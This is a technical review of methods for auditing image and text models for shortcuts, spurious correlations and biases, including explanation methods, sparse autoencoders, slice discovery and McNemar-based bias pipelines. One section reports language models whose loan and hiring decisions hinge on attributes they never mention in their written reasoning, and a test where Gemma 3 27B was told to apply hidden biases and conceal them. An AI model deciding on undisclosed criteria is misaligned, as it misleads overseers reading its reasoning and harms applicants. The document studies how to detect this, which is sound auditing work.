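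To confirm that a model used the cue, the team added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the affected class and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They classified models with a switch rate above 85% as shortcut models and those with a rate below 10% for every cue and class as normal.

They then tested three families of explanation:

- Heatmaps, made by four methods that all start from the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly.
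- Concept activation, in which the user collects images that show a concept, such as the wrist, and the method measures how strongly a class depends on it.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction.

They measured the similarity between heatmaps with an index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

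| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

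The top row suggests that heatmaps can reveal a visible cue when the image contains it. The bottom row suggests that they also give false alarms, because they highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of the normal model matched the tag better (0.76) than those of the shortcut model (0.71). All four methods did poorly on the blurred background.

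The second row represents an auditor who sees only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this auditor, but the numbers do not clearly support that, because for three of the methods the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. To know whether an auditor could learn anything from the difference, one would have to compare it with the difference between two normal models. The case is also unusually hard, because a test set from the same source as the training data would normally contain the cue, as the horse pictures did.

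Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as particular joints, the results for shortcut and normal models looked alike. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Training-point ranking placed images with the cue at the top of the list only if the user had picked a test image that contained it. A user who checked only whether the top images belonged to the right class might trust the shortcut model more, since every training image with the cue came from that class.

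Finally, 200people judged dog classifiers using either one of the three kinds of explanation or predictions alone. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible spurious cues. They all rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
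|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut model. Heatmaps and concept activation may have made people slightly more cautious, since people using them gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4. With a warning, only the people using concept activation rejected the shortcut model.

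### The reply and what survives it

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures have no clear baseline, and that results can't be compared between families of explanation because each family has its own measure. They made ideal heatmaps that highlighted a planted stripe perfectly, and heatmaps of pure noise. On the first measure in their heatmap table, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

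They instead train a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a shortcut model. They trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is chance. The ideal heatmaps scored 82% and the noise scored 51%.

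With real explanation methods, every score was above 50% on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. Heatmaps scored 72% to 83% on one set and at least 98% on the other. Influential training examples scored 68% to 89%, and extracted concepts scored 57% to 74%. On the set where heatmaps did best, the classifier could recognise a shortcut model even from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps.

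This weakens the conclusions that Adebayo and colleagues draw from their similarity scores, including those about false alarms. A map of pure noise can apparently closely resemble the correct map, so a score of 0.56 for a normal model does not prove that its heatmap highlighted the tag. Their point about concept activation is unaffected, because that method can only test the concepts a user supplies.

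The user study's finding also still stands, because Cardozo and colleagues did not repeat the study and they agree that people often cannot see the information in an explanation. Their classifier doesn't solve the auditor's problem either. It was trained on 70 models that used a particular cue and then had to recognise other models that used the same cue. Someone who could train those 70 models would already know what to look for. The experiment shows only that explanations contain traces of a shortcut and that a program can learn to detect them from examples, although the paper's title refers to "unknown" correlations.

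An auditor can still look through heatmaps for visible cues, as long as the images come from the same source as the training data. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut. A highlighted cue needs a further test, such as removing it from the image.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept activation needs a person to name the concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of features from a network's internal activity, and someone names them afterwards. The activity at one layer is a list of numbers, and a single number can respond to several concepts. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one and then tries to rebuild the original from it. One common version minimises

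squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the sizes of the features

The λ term pushes most features to zero, so only a few describe each input. This works because a large collection of texts covers many concepts but a single sentence usually contains only a few. As a result, many features each respond to one recognisable concept, such as citations in scientific papers. A language model names a feature by comparing texts that activate it with texts that do not.

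Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering concepts that nobody specified, a case they first made in 2025. They distinguish this from tasks where the user already knows the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. In one example of discovery, a research group looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. The group found more statistically significant concepts by using a sparse autoencoder than by using topic models or asking a language model, and human raters judged those concepts more helpful.

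Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a worked example that is closer to an audit. Their toolkit, which they released in December 2025, passes each text through a language model and records which of about 65,000 features it activates. It then looks for pairs of features that occur together unusually often, using

NPMI = log[P(both) / (P(one) × P(other))] / −log P(both)

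This value is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each appear in 2% of texts and appear together in 1%, the value is 0.70. The toolkit then removes pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet", because their link is obvious.

The team applied this to 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, a language model that learned from pairs of prompts and responses. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. When the team read the examples, they found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The people who built the dataset had told the model that generated those answers to include it.

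Jiang and colleagues then checked whether Tulu-3 had learned this pattern. They wrote new prompts that varied five features, and the model used the sentence most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. This happened even in some programming questions. A related model without this training never used the sentence. The team also asked a language model to look for correlations in the same data, but it missed this one.

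The sentence is harmless in itself, and a test that scored only the final answers would never reveal it. The example also shows how a model can come to use a spurious correlation in its training data. The autoencoder analysed the training texts and not Tulu-3, so it found only the correlation. Tulu-3's responses to the new prompts showed that the model had learned it.

To test the toolkit, the team mixed ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit found the correlations. A language model given the same texts found the correlations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

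Sparse autoencoders do worse on other tasks. Peng and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks of detecting a known concept in text. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activity directly. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods such as prompting were better than sparse autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at making a model write about them. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

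Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to information the autoencoder loses when it rebuilds the activity. This loss is a problem when a user wants to detect a concept reliably. It matters less in discovery, because the feature only has to suggest an idea, which the user can then test directly on the data without the autoencoder.

That argument covers false suggestions but not missed cues. If an autoencoder has no feature for a cue, it will miss that cue, and no later check will reveal the gap. The features depend on the autoencoder's training data, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found with chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. An auditor should therefore use sparse autoencoders to generate suspicions, and should not treat an empty result as a sign that the model has no shortcuts. The results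 here also concern only text, so an autoencoder for chest X-rays would need its own evidence.

### Running many detectors at once

Since every method misses some shortcuts, running several might give a more reliable answer. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package with 20 detectors and benchmark 13 of them. The package looks for information about an attribute, such as sex, that remains in a model's embeddings after accounting for the diagnosis. Some detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the embedding. Others cluster the embeddings, compare predictions between groups, or look for examples that a model learns unusually slowly. The package then counts how many detectors flag a possible shortcut.

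The team first tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings with a known difference between two groups. With a small difference, 5 raised a flag, and with a large one, 8 did. But three detectors raised a flag every time even when there was no difference at all, so the team recommends leaving them out. They ran the package on embeddings from up to seven image models and report both counts:

| Data | Attribute | Detectors that flagged it, of 13 | Without the three unreliable ones, of 10 |
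|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC chest X-rays | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC chest X-rays | Age, race | 5 | 2 |
| Celebrity faces | Three features linked to gender | 10 | 7 |

The detectors agree well on faces, where the link with gender is strong and easy to see, but not on chest X-rays. In the artificial data, requiring at least seven flags prevented all false alarms. No MIMIC result in the table reaches seven. However, sex averaged seven flags (four without the unreliable detectors) when the team looked at more homogeneous groups of patients.

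The probes detected sex in the chest X-ray embeddings but not race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models represent race in a way too complicated for simple probes to detect but not for other detectors. That is possible, and other researchers have recovered race from chest X-ray embeddings with small neural networks. But this package provides little evidence for it. On MIMIC, three of the five detectors that flagged race are the unreliable ones. The frequency-based detector, another that often raised flags on X-rays, also flagged all the artificial data that contained no difference when the embeddings had 512 numbers. For each image model, the same detectors flagged age and race, which suggests that the flags partly reflect how the detectors behave rather than anything specific to race.

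The package works even if the model makes no errors on the test set. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, so outside auditors can use it if they can obtain embeddings. Like the King's College method, it requires a label for every attribute it tests. Cajas and colleagues point out that a flag does not prove that the model uses the attribute.

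## How to check whether a discovered slice is real

A group returned by a discovery algorithm is only a hypothesis about where the model fails. The algorithm is more likely to include examples the model gets wrong, so the model's accuracy on the group can be far lower than on similar examples.

In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of zebras with people and the model gets 900 right. If an algorithm returns only the 100 misclassified pictures, the group is coherent and the model's accuracy on it is 0%. Someone who sees a zebra and a person in every picture may conclude that the model can't handle such pictures. But if the model is also right on 90% of zebra pictures without people, the people make no difference to its accuracy.

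Milder selection distorts the figure too. Let p be the model's true accuracy on pictures of a certain kind, and suppose the algorithm puts a share a of the errors and a share b of the correct cases into the group. Then

accuracy on the group = b × p / (b × p + a × (1 − p))

With p = 90%, accuracy on the group is 64% if an error is five times as likely to be included as a correct case, and 47% if it is ten times as likely. Running the same algorithm on new data does not remove this distortion. Domino and PlaneSpot, for example, use the model's predictions or confidence to form groups, so they would again be more likely to include errors than correct cases.

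A real slice can also look worse than it is. In the drain study, films without a drain were very common among the missed pneumothoraces, but the network still detected 85% of the pneumothoraces without a drain at the threshold used.

A second kind of selection occurs when an auditor compares many groups and reports the worst. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give an example in *Measurement Under Selection*, using a language model that answered questions about long documents. They split the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set and tested 34 properties of the questions, such as their length. On the discovery set, 20 properties had a gap in error rate of at least 10 points, but only one gap was clearly larger than those that appeared when the properties were randomly shuffled. That gap fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 points on the held-out set. The true gap may not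 be zero, but the 36-point estimate was probably much too large.

### The check in five steps

1. Describe the group in words, using a single characteristic.
2. Collect fresh examples that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them wrong.
3. Measure the gap between the model's accuracy on these examples and its accuracy on a comparable reference set.
4. Look for counter-examples.
5. Revise the description and test the new version on examples that played no part in the revision.

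The description has to be clear enough for another person to apply. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study described below, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) warned participants against phrases like "small tennis rackets", because people disagree about what is small. "Tennis rackets designed for children" is better. Even clear descriptions need rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", the team required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The team members who applied these rules did not know how often the model had failed on the pictures, so the failure rate could not influence their decisions.

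The simplest way to collect examples is to label a whole new test set for the characteristic. If that takes too long, an auditor can use a network such as CLIP to rank images by how well they match the description, then check the top results by hand. But this search tends to return easy images. The network that Johnson and colleagues tested found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. They suspect that CLIP ranks pictures higher when the object is in full view. The reference set should therefore come from the same kind of search. Otherwise, the auditor could miss a real weakness on "broccoli on pizza" because the search returned only the clearest pictures of it.

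The number of fresh examples determines how small a gap the auditor can detect. If the model is right on 70% of a group, 15 examples give an interval of about ±23 points, 40 give ±14 and 320 give ±5.

Repantis and colleagues tested a held-out check by shuffling the model's errors so that no real pattern remained, then looking for patterns with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Across three datasets, they found at least one false pattern in 5% to 7% of runs. When they also required a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-out data, this fell to about 1.5%. However, a small held-out check can miss real slices, and each half of their data contained only 55 to 80 examples. In simulations of that size, their own method, which sets its threshold using shuffled properties, confirmed a true gap of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 to 47 points to be confirmed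 in 80% of runs.

Two kinds of counter-example help test a slice's description. If the model is correct on many examples that fit the description, the description is too broad or names the wrong characteristic. If the model also fails on similar examples that do not fit, the description may be too narrow. Plumb and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns "zebras with people" when the model is weak on all zebras. An auditor who looked only at zebras with people would miss the wider problem. The trend test that Zhang and colleagues use in GH-ESD is a further safeguard, because a high error rate alone could also come from a noisy grouping or from errors by the model used to match images to the description.

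A revised description has to be tested on new examples. If an auditor changes "snow" to "heavy snow" because the model handled light snow well, the pictures that prompted the change can't also confirm the new description.

### A controlled study of what people conclude

Many developers of discovery methods judge the groups they find by coherence, often by looking at a few images from each. Johnson and colleagues instead tested whether people who look at such groups reach correct conclusions about the model. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs from COCO, a public dataset, and studied its failures to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four groups from each of Domino and PlaneSpot, plus four random sets of misclassified images, for a total of 60 slices.

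The 15 participants each saw 12 slices without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, a participant looked at 20 images with the errors marked, described a group that the network did badly on, and selected the images that matched the description. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To test a hypothesis, the team searched for images with CLIP, inspected up to 80 results and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on 100 images found by searching for the object's name. Of the 136, 70 (51%) were correct.

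The team repeated the test in two other ways. In one, they compared the matching images with all images of the object. In the other, they made the same comparison but searched for images that matched the description better than they matched the object's name alone.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses, main procedure | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
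| Correct, with the alternative search | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Images matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

In the main test, Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its lead over PlaneSpot (p = 0.06) and PlaneSpot's lead over random errors (p = 0.38) were not. The ranking of the three is more reliable than any single percentage, because it stayed the same under every procedure while the overall share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%.

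The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats all hypotheses as independent even though three people described each slice and each participant wrote 12 hypotheses. There were only 20 slices per method. The matching images also came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, so some images from a slice could reappear in the test of its description. This would tend to make hypotheses look more correct than they were.

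Looking at random errors, with no other work, led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time. Using Domino roughly doubled that rate, but about a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were still wrong.

#### Coherence and correctness

Coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that matched a description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with correctness. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Domino's slices led to more correct hypotheses than PlaneSpot's, although the two sets were about equally coherent.

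With roughly 85 hypotheses, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.08 runs from about −0.13 to 0.29, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Coherence is a poor guide because of how the examples are selected. The 100 misclassified zebra pictures are coherent, but the description that fits them all misdescribes the model's behavior.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Domino had described one group of errors as a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom. The description is clear, but the model failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

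#### Different readers, different hypotheses

All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including a PlaneSpot slice they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The scoring was generous, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, participants could write whatever they liked and often named two groups at once, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with striped animals. The main study asked for one group per slice, so participants who saw a mixed slice may have picked different parts of it. In that case, more than one of their hypotheses could be correct. An auditor can therefore ask several people to describe a slice independently and then test all their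 descriptions.

#### Limits of the study

All 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Radiologists looking at chest X-rays might recognise patterns that students would miss, or bring their own assumptions. The study also covered only one network, five objects from one dataset, and one kind of error. The team left out 44 hypotheses for lack of matching images, so the study provides little evidence about rare groups, which are often the ones an auditor worries about. With as few as 15 images per hypothesis, a gap could pass or miss the 20-point threshold by chance alone.

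### Tools that let people test their own hypotheses

Participants in this study saw a fixed set of images and could not check their ideas. Several said they wanted to see more, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check how good a description was. Interactive tools allow this, but their developers have rarely measured whether users reach correct conclusions.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that clusters the false alarms and missed objects of models that locate objects in images. The clustering uses an embedding of each object combined with one of its surroundings. A vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language model turns the answers into an explanation of the whole cluster. Users can edit the clusters and explanations, select a region on a map of the errors, or type in their own hypothesis.

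Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance or autonomous driving each tried *VISLIX* for half an hour. One suspected that a car detector performed poorly in snow, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until the slice contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The tool reported a precision (the share of detections that were right) of 0.38 and a recall (the share of cars found) of 0.27 for this slice. Calculated from the published counts, precision and recall for the whole validation set were 0.80 and 0.78.

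This evidence is weaker than it looks because the slice could be missing snowy pictures in which the detector found every car. The text search covers explanations of errors, and the tool adds correct detections only if they lie very close to those errors in the embedding. The two figures imply that the slice contained only three correct detections. A proper test would collect all the snowy pictures first and then count the errors.

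The written explanations can also mislead. According to one, a dog detector raised false alarms because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the detector had found only part of the dog. The study collected ratings and comments from the six experts, who were mostly positive, but did not check whether the experts' conclusions were correct. Yan and colleagues leave searching beyond the validation set to future work.

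*VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) presents a tool that lets users look for counter-examples while they search for biases in models that match images with text. A user might enter "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". The tool ranks the images by how well they match each caption and measures how far each image moves up or down between the two rankings. Once the user has started a slice, the tool can show counter-examples, which are similar clusters that moved in the opposite direction.

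In Slyman and colleagues' study of 22 people, many users of a plain sorted list put together a slice they called "formal wear" that contained only men in suits. A *VLSlice* user who began with a similar slice looked at the opposing clusters, renamed it "men in suits" and searched separately for women's formal clothing. *VLSlice* users also collected larger and more coherent slices. They missed slightly fewer images that belonged in their slices, but this difference was not significant. Users of the plain list were still fairly confident in the coherence of their slices, rating it 5.1 out of 7 on average. The study did not test whether users' conclusions about the model held on new images.

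Gao and colleagues tested their tool, AdaVision, in a study with 40 people. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the answers from the model being tested as right or wrong, and the tool then looks for more pictures like the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions to try. Users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched only by description.

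Because AdaVision steers towards failures, the failure rate during a session exaggerates the problem. Gao and colleagues therefore took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions, some run by a member of the team, and 30 from each of two versions of Domino that write captions automatically. For each description, they searched again using only its text and labelled the first 50 matching images, leaving out any that AdaVision users had already seen. The table gives the average failure rates of two image classifiers.

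| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first caption method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second caption method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision descriptions came from sessions with ViT-H/14, but they also identified weaknesses in ResNet-50. Domino's captions led to harder images than searches for the object's name, though the gap in failure rate was only 6 to 7 percentage points for ViT-H/14. Gao and colleagues describe Domino's rates as close to the baseline. That is true if the baseline is the failure rate on the original test photographs (11.5% for ViT-H/14), but that rate uses a different definition of failure, while the name searches use the same definition as Domino's rates.

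The comparison also excludes captions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which were 62% of the first method's captions and 33% of the second's. Poor captions may partly explain why Domino looks weaker here than in the study by Johnson and colleagues, where people wrote the descriptions. The classifier here was also much stronger, so Domino had fewer errors to work with.

Gao and colleagues also tested the AdaVision descriptions by using them to repair the model. They trained ViT-H/14 further on 20 images for each of the 30 descriptions, and its accuracy on other images that fitted the descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it only to 82.5%. Accuracy on matching images from a separate Google search also rose, from 76.7% to 90.6%, so the improvement was not limited to the collection that AdaVision had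 searched.

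## How to propose and test biases with language models

A language model can propose candidate biases before any testing starts, instead of describing groups that an algorithm has already found. In several pipelines published in 2026, the language model lists attributes or cues that might matter, a program edits inputs to add or remove each one, and a statistical test identifies which edits change the audited model's decisions. The auditor doesn't have to supply the attributes. These pipelines can also detect a bias when the audited model makes no errors, because the test measures changes in decisions rather than accuracy.

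### From 30 inputs to counterfactual pairs

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) audited language models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They looked for what they call unverbalized biases, where an attribute shifts the model's decisions but the model does not give it as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Someone who checks only that reasoning would miss the bias.

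The pipeline runs as follows:

1. Turn the task's inputs into embeddings, divide them into 10 clusters with k-means and pick 3 inputs from each.
2. Show these 30 inputs to a language model (OpenAI's o3) and ask which attributes might sway a biased or dishonest human. It sees the inputs but not the audited model's decisions. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing it.
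3. Have another language model (GPT-4.1-mini) follow these instructions and write a counterfactual pair for each input. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per attribute, and the pipeline drops the attribute if fewer than 75% of them change little else.
4. Drop attributes that the audited model already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
5. Run the audited model on both versions of about 200 inputs, then on larger batches. After each batch, drop attributes that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed, and test the rest.

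The hiring task used 1,336 résumés, the loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications, and the admissions task used 1,500 synthetic applications. For loans, o3 produced 256 candidate biases, of which 152 remained after duplicates and badly edited pairs were removed. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the seven audited models, already mentioned 68 of these as reasons for its decisions, which left 84 to test.

### McNemar's test and early stopping

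If the model decides both versions of an input the same way, the pair says nothing about the direction of a bias. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Let b be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and c the number where it accepts only the version without it. If the attribute has no effect, changes in the two directions are equally likely, and with enough changes

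z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

follows a standard normal distribution. The effect size is (b − c) / n, where n is the number of pairs. It equals the difference between the two acceptance rates.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and the decision changes in 100 of them, 65 in favour of the attribute and 35 against. The effect is 3 percentage points, z is 3.0 and the p-value is about 0.003. If only 40 decisions change, 35 in favour and 5 against, the effect is still 3 points, but z is 4.7 and the p-value is about 0.000002.

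The audited models answer with some randomness, so a few decisions would change even if the two versions were identical. These changes cancel out on average in b − c, but they add to b + c and weaken the test. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence of bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority, with p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³ over 1,490 pairs. These figures imply that about 150 decisions changed, and that in about 30 of them the version describing a minority applicant was the one rejected.

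The pipeline applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, the threshold is 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. Testing again after every batch creates further chances of a false alarm, so Arcuschin and colleagues use the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which demands stronger evidence early on:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z* / √t)]

Here t is the fraction of the data used so far, z* is the value of z needed on the full data, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a final threshold of 0.0006, z* is 3.43. Halfway through the data, z has to reach 4.85, a p-value of about one in a million.

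The pipeline also stops testing an attribute if, after at least 25 changed decisions, a simulation estimates a less than 1% chance that the attribute will reach significance. Together, the two stopping rules cut the cost by about a third.

### Known and new biases

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The table groups related attributes.

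| Task | Applicants favoured | Models | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants, mostly signalled by name | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Writers of correct English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Writers with a formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
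| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

In 2025, Karvonen and Marks had found the gender and race biases in hiring by hand, using the same résumés. They measured larger effects, of 6 to 12 points, but also found that written reasoning reduces these biases. The effects of Spanish fluency, correct English and formal writing were new. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested these three attributes on the other tasks, none was an unverbalized bias there.

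The religion effect comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application named a minority religion instead of a majority one. The p-value is 9 × 10⁻⁷, but the published 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which is far too wide for such a small p-value. An interval that matched the p-value would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The published one is probably wider because its formula (Agresti-Caffo) treats the paired versions of each application as independent samples. This probably also explains why 17 of the 52 published intervals include zero, even though every finding passed a significance threshold much stricter than the usual 5%.

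The pipeline keeps only unverbalized biases, so it excludes some of the largest effects. In hiring, an address in the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, but the pipeline dropped it because the model always gave it as a reason. Correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model gave it as a reason in 79% of its answers.

Grok 4.1 Fast had only three reported biases, partly because it often mentions applicants' backgrounds. For one race attribute in admissions, the filter found mentions in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary answers and 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. Grok sometimes brings up an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the filter can wrongly count this as a reason for its decision. An auditor who cares more about the decisions than the honesty of the reasoning should therefore also test the attributes that the filter drops.

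Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applicants according to 20 attributes and not to reveal this. The pipeline found 34 of the resulting 40 biases and identified the direction of each correctly. But the 20 attributes came from the pipeline's own earlier candidates, so the experiment tests the edits and the statistics but not the proposer.

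Repeated runs partly show what a single run misses. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, the effects of correct English and formal tone four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

### What the pipeline costs

The study cost $5,043 in language model fees, or about $97 for each of its 52 findings. Many of these findings are versions of the same bias. In hiring, for example, six attributes describe gender. Counting each kind of bias once per model and task, as in the table, leaves 31 biases at about $163 each.

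| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | $1.19 |
| Writing the edited inputs | $1,247 |
| Checking the quality of the edits | $111 |
| Answers of the audited models to the edited inputs | $3,512 |
| Everything else | $173 |

The cost of an audit depends heavily on the audited model's price. The audit cost $1,487 in fees for Claude Sonnet 4 and $31 for Gemma 3 12B. For a new task with 1,000 inputs and 100 candidates, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and another $10 to $350 per audited model. These figures leave out staff time.

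### Candidates as executable rules

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts in text classifiers whose training data is available. Their main test uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the large MNLI dataset.

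UNMASK asks for each candidate as a line of program code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It works in these stages:

1. Show GPT-4o batches of 40 training examples without labels and ask for up to five patterns per batch. A sample of 5,000 examples gave 625 candidates.
2. Run the code on the examples, have a second language model (Qwen3-32B) check whether it matches the description, and rewrite it if not. Removing faulty and duplicate rules left 172.
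3. Test whether each rule is linked to a label, using Fisher's exact test (which compares proportions in a two-by-two table) and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Repeat the test on held-out data, and keep the ten best rules that pass both times.
4. Check whether the classifier predicts the linked label too often when the rule is true but the label is wrong.
5. Have GPT-4o edit texts so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the original label.
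6. Measure how far the classifier's probability for the linked label falls. A rule counts as a confirmed shortcut if the average fall exceeds 3 points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

The word "never" shows why the edits are necessary. In MNLI, about 53% of hypotheses with a negation word contradict their premise, compared with about 28% of the others, so the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for hypotheses with a negation word. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this odds ratio to "never" alone in their introduction, but report it for a list of 21 negation words in their results. Either way, it describes the dataset and does not show what a model trained on it has learned.

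The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten rules, and the probability changes appear to be for BERT.

| Rule | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited texts | Change in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
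| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

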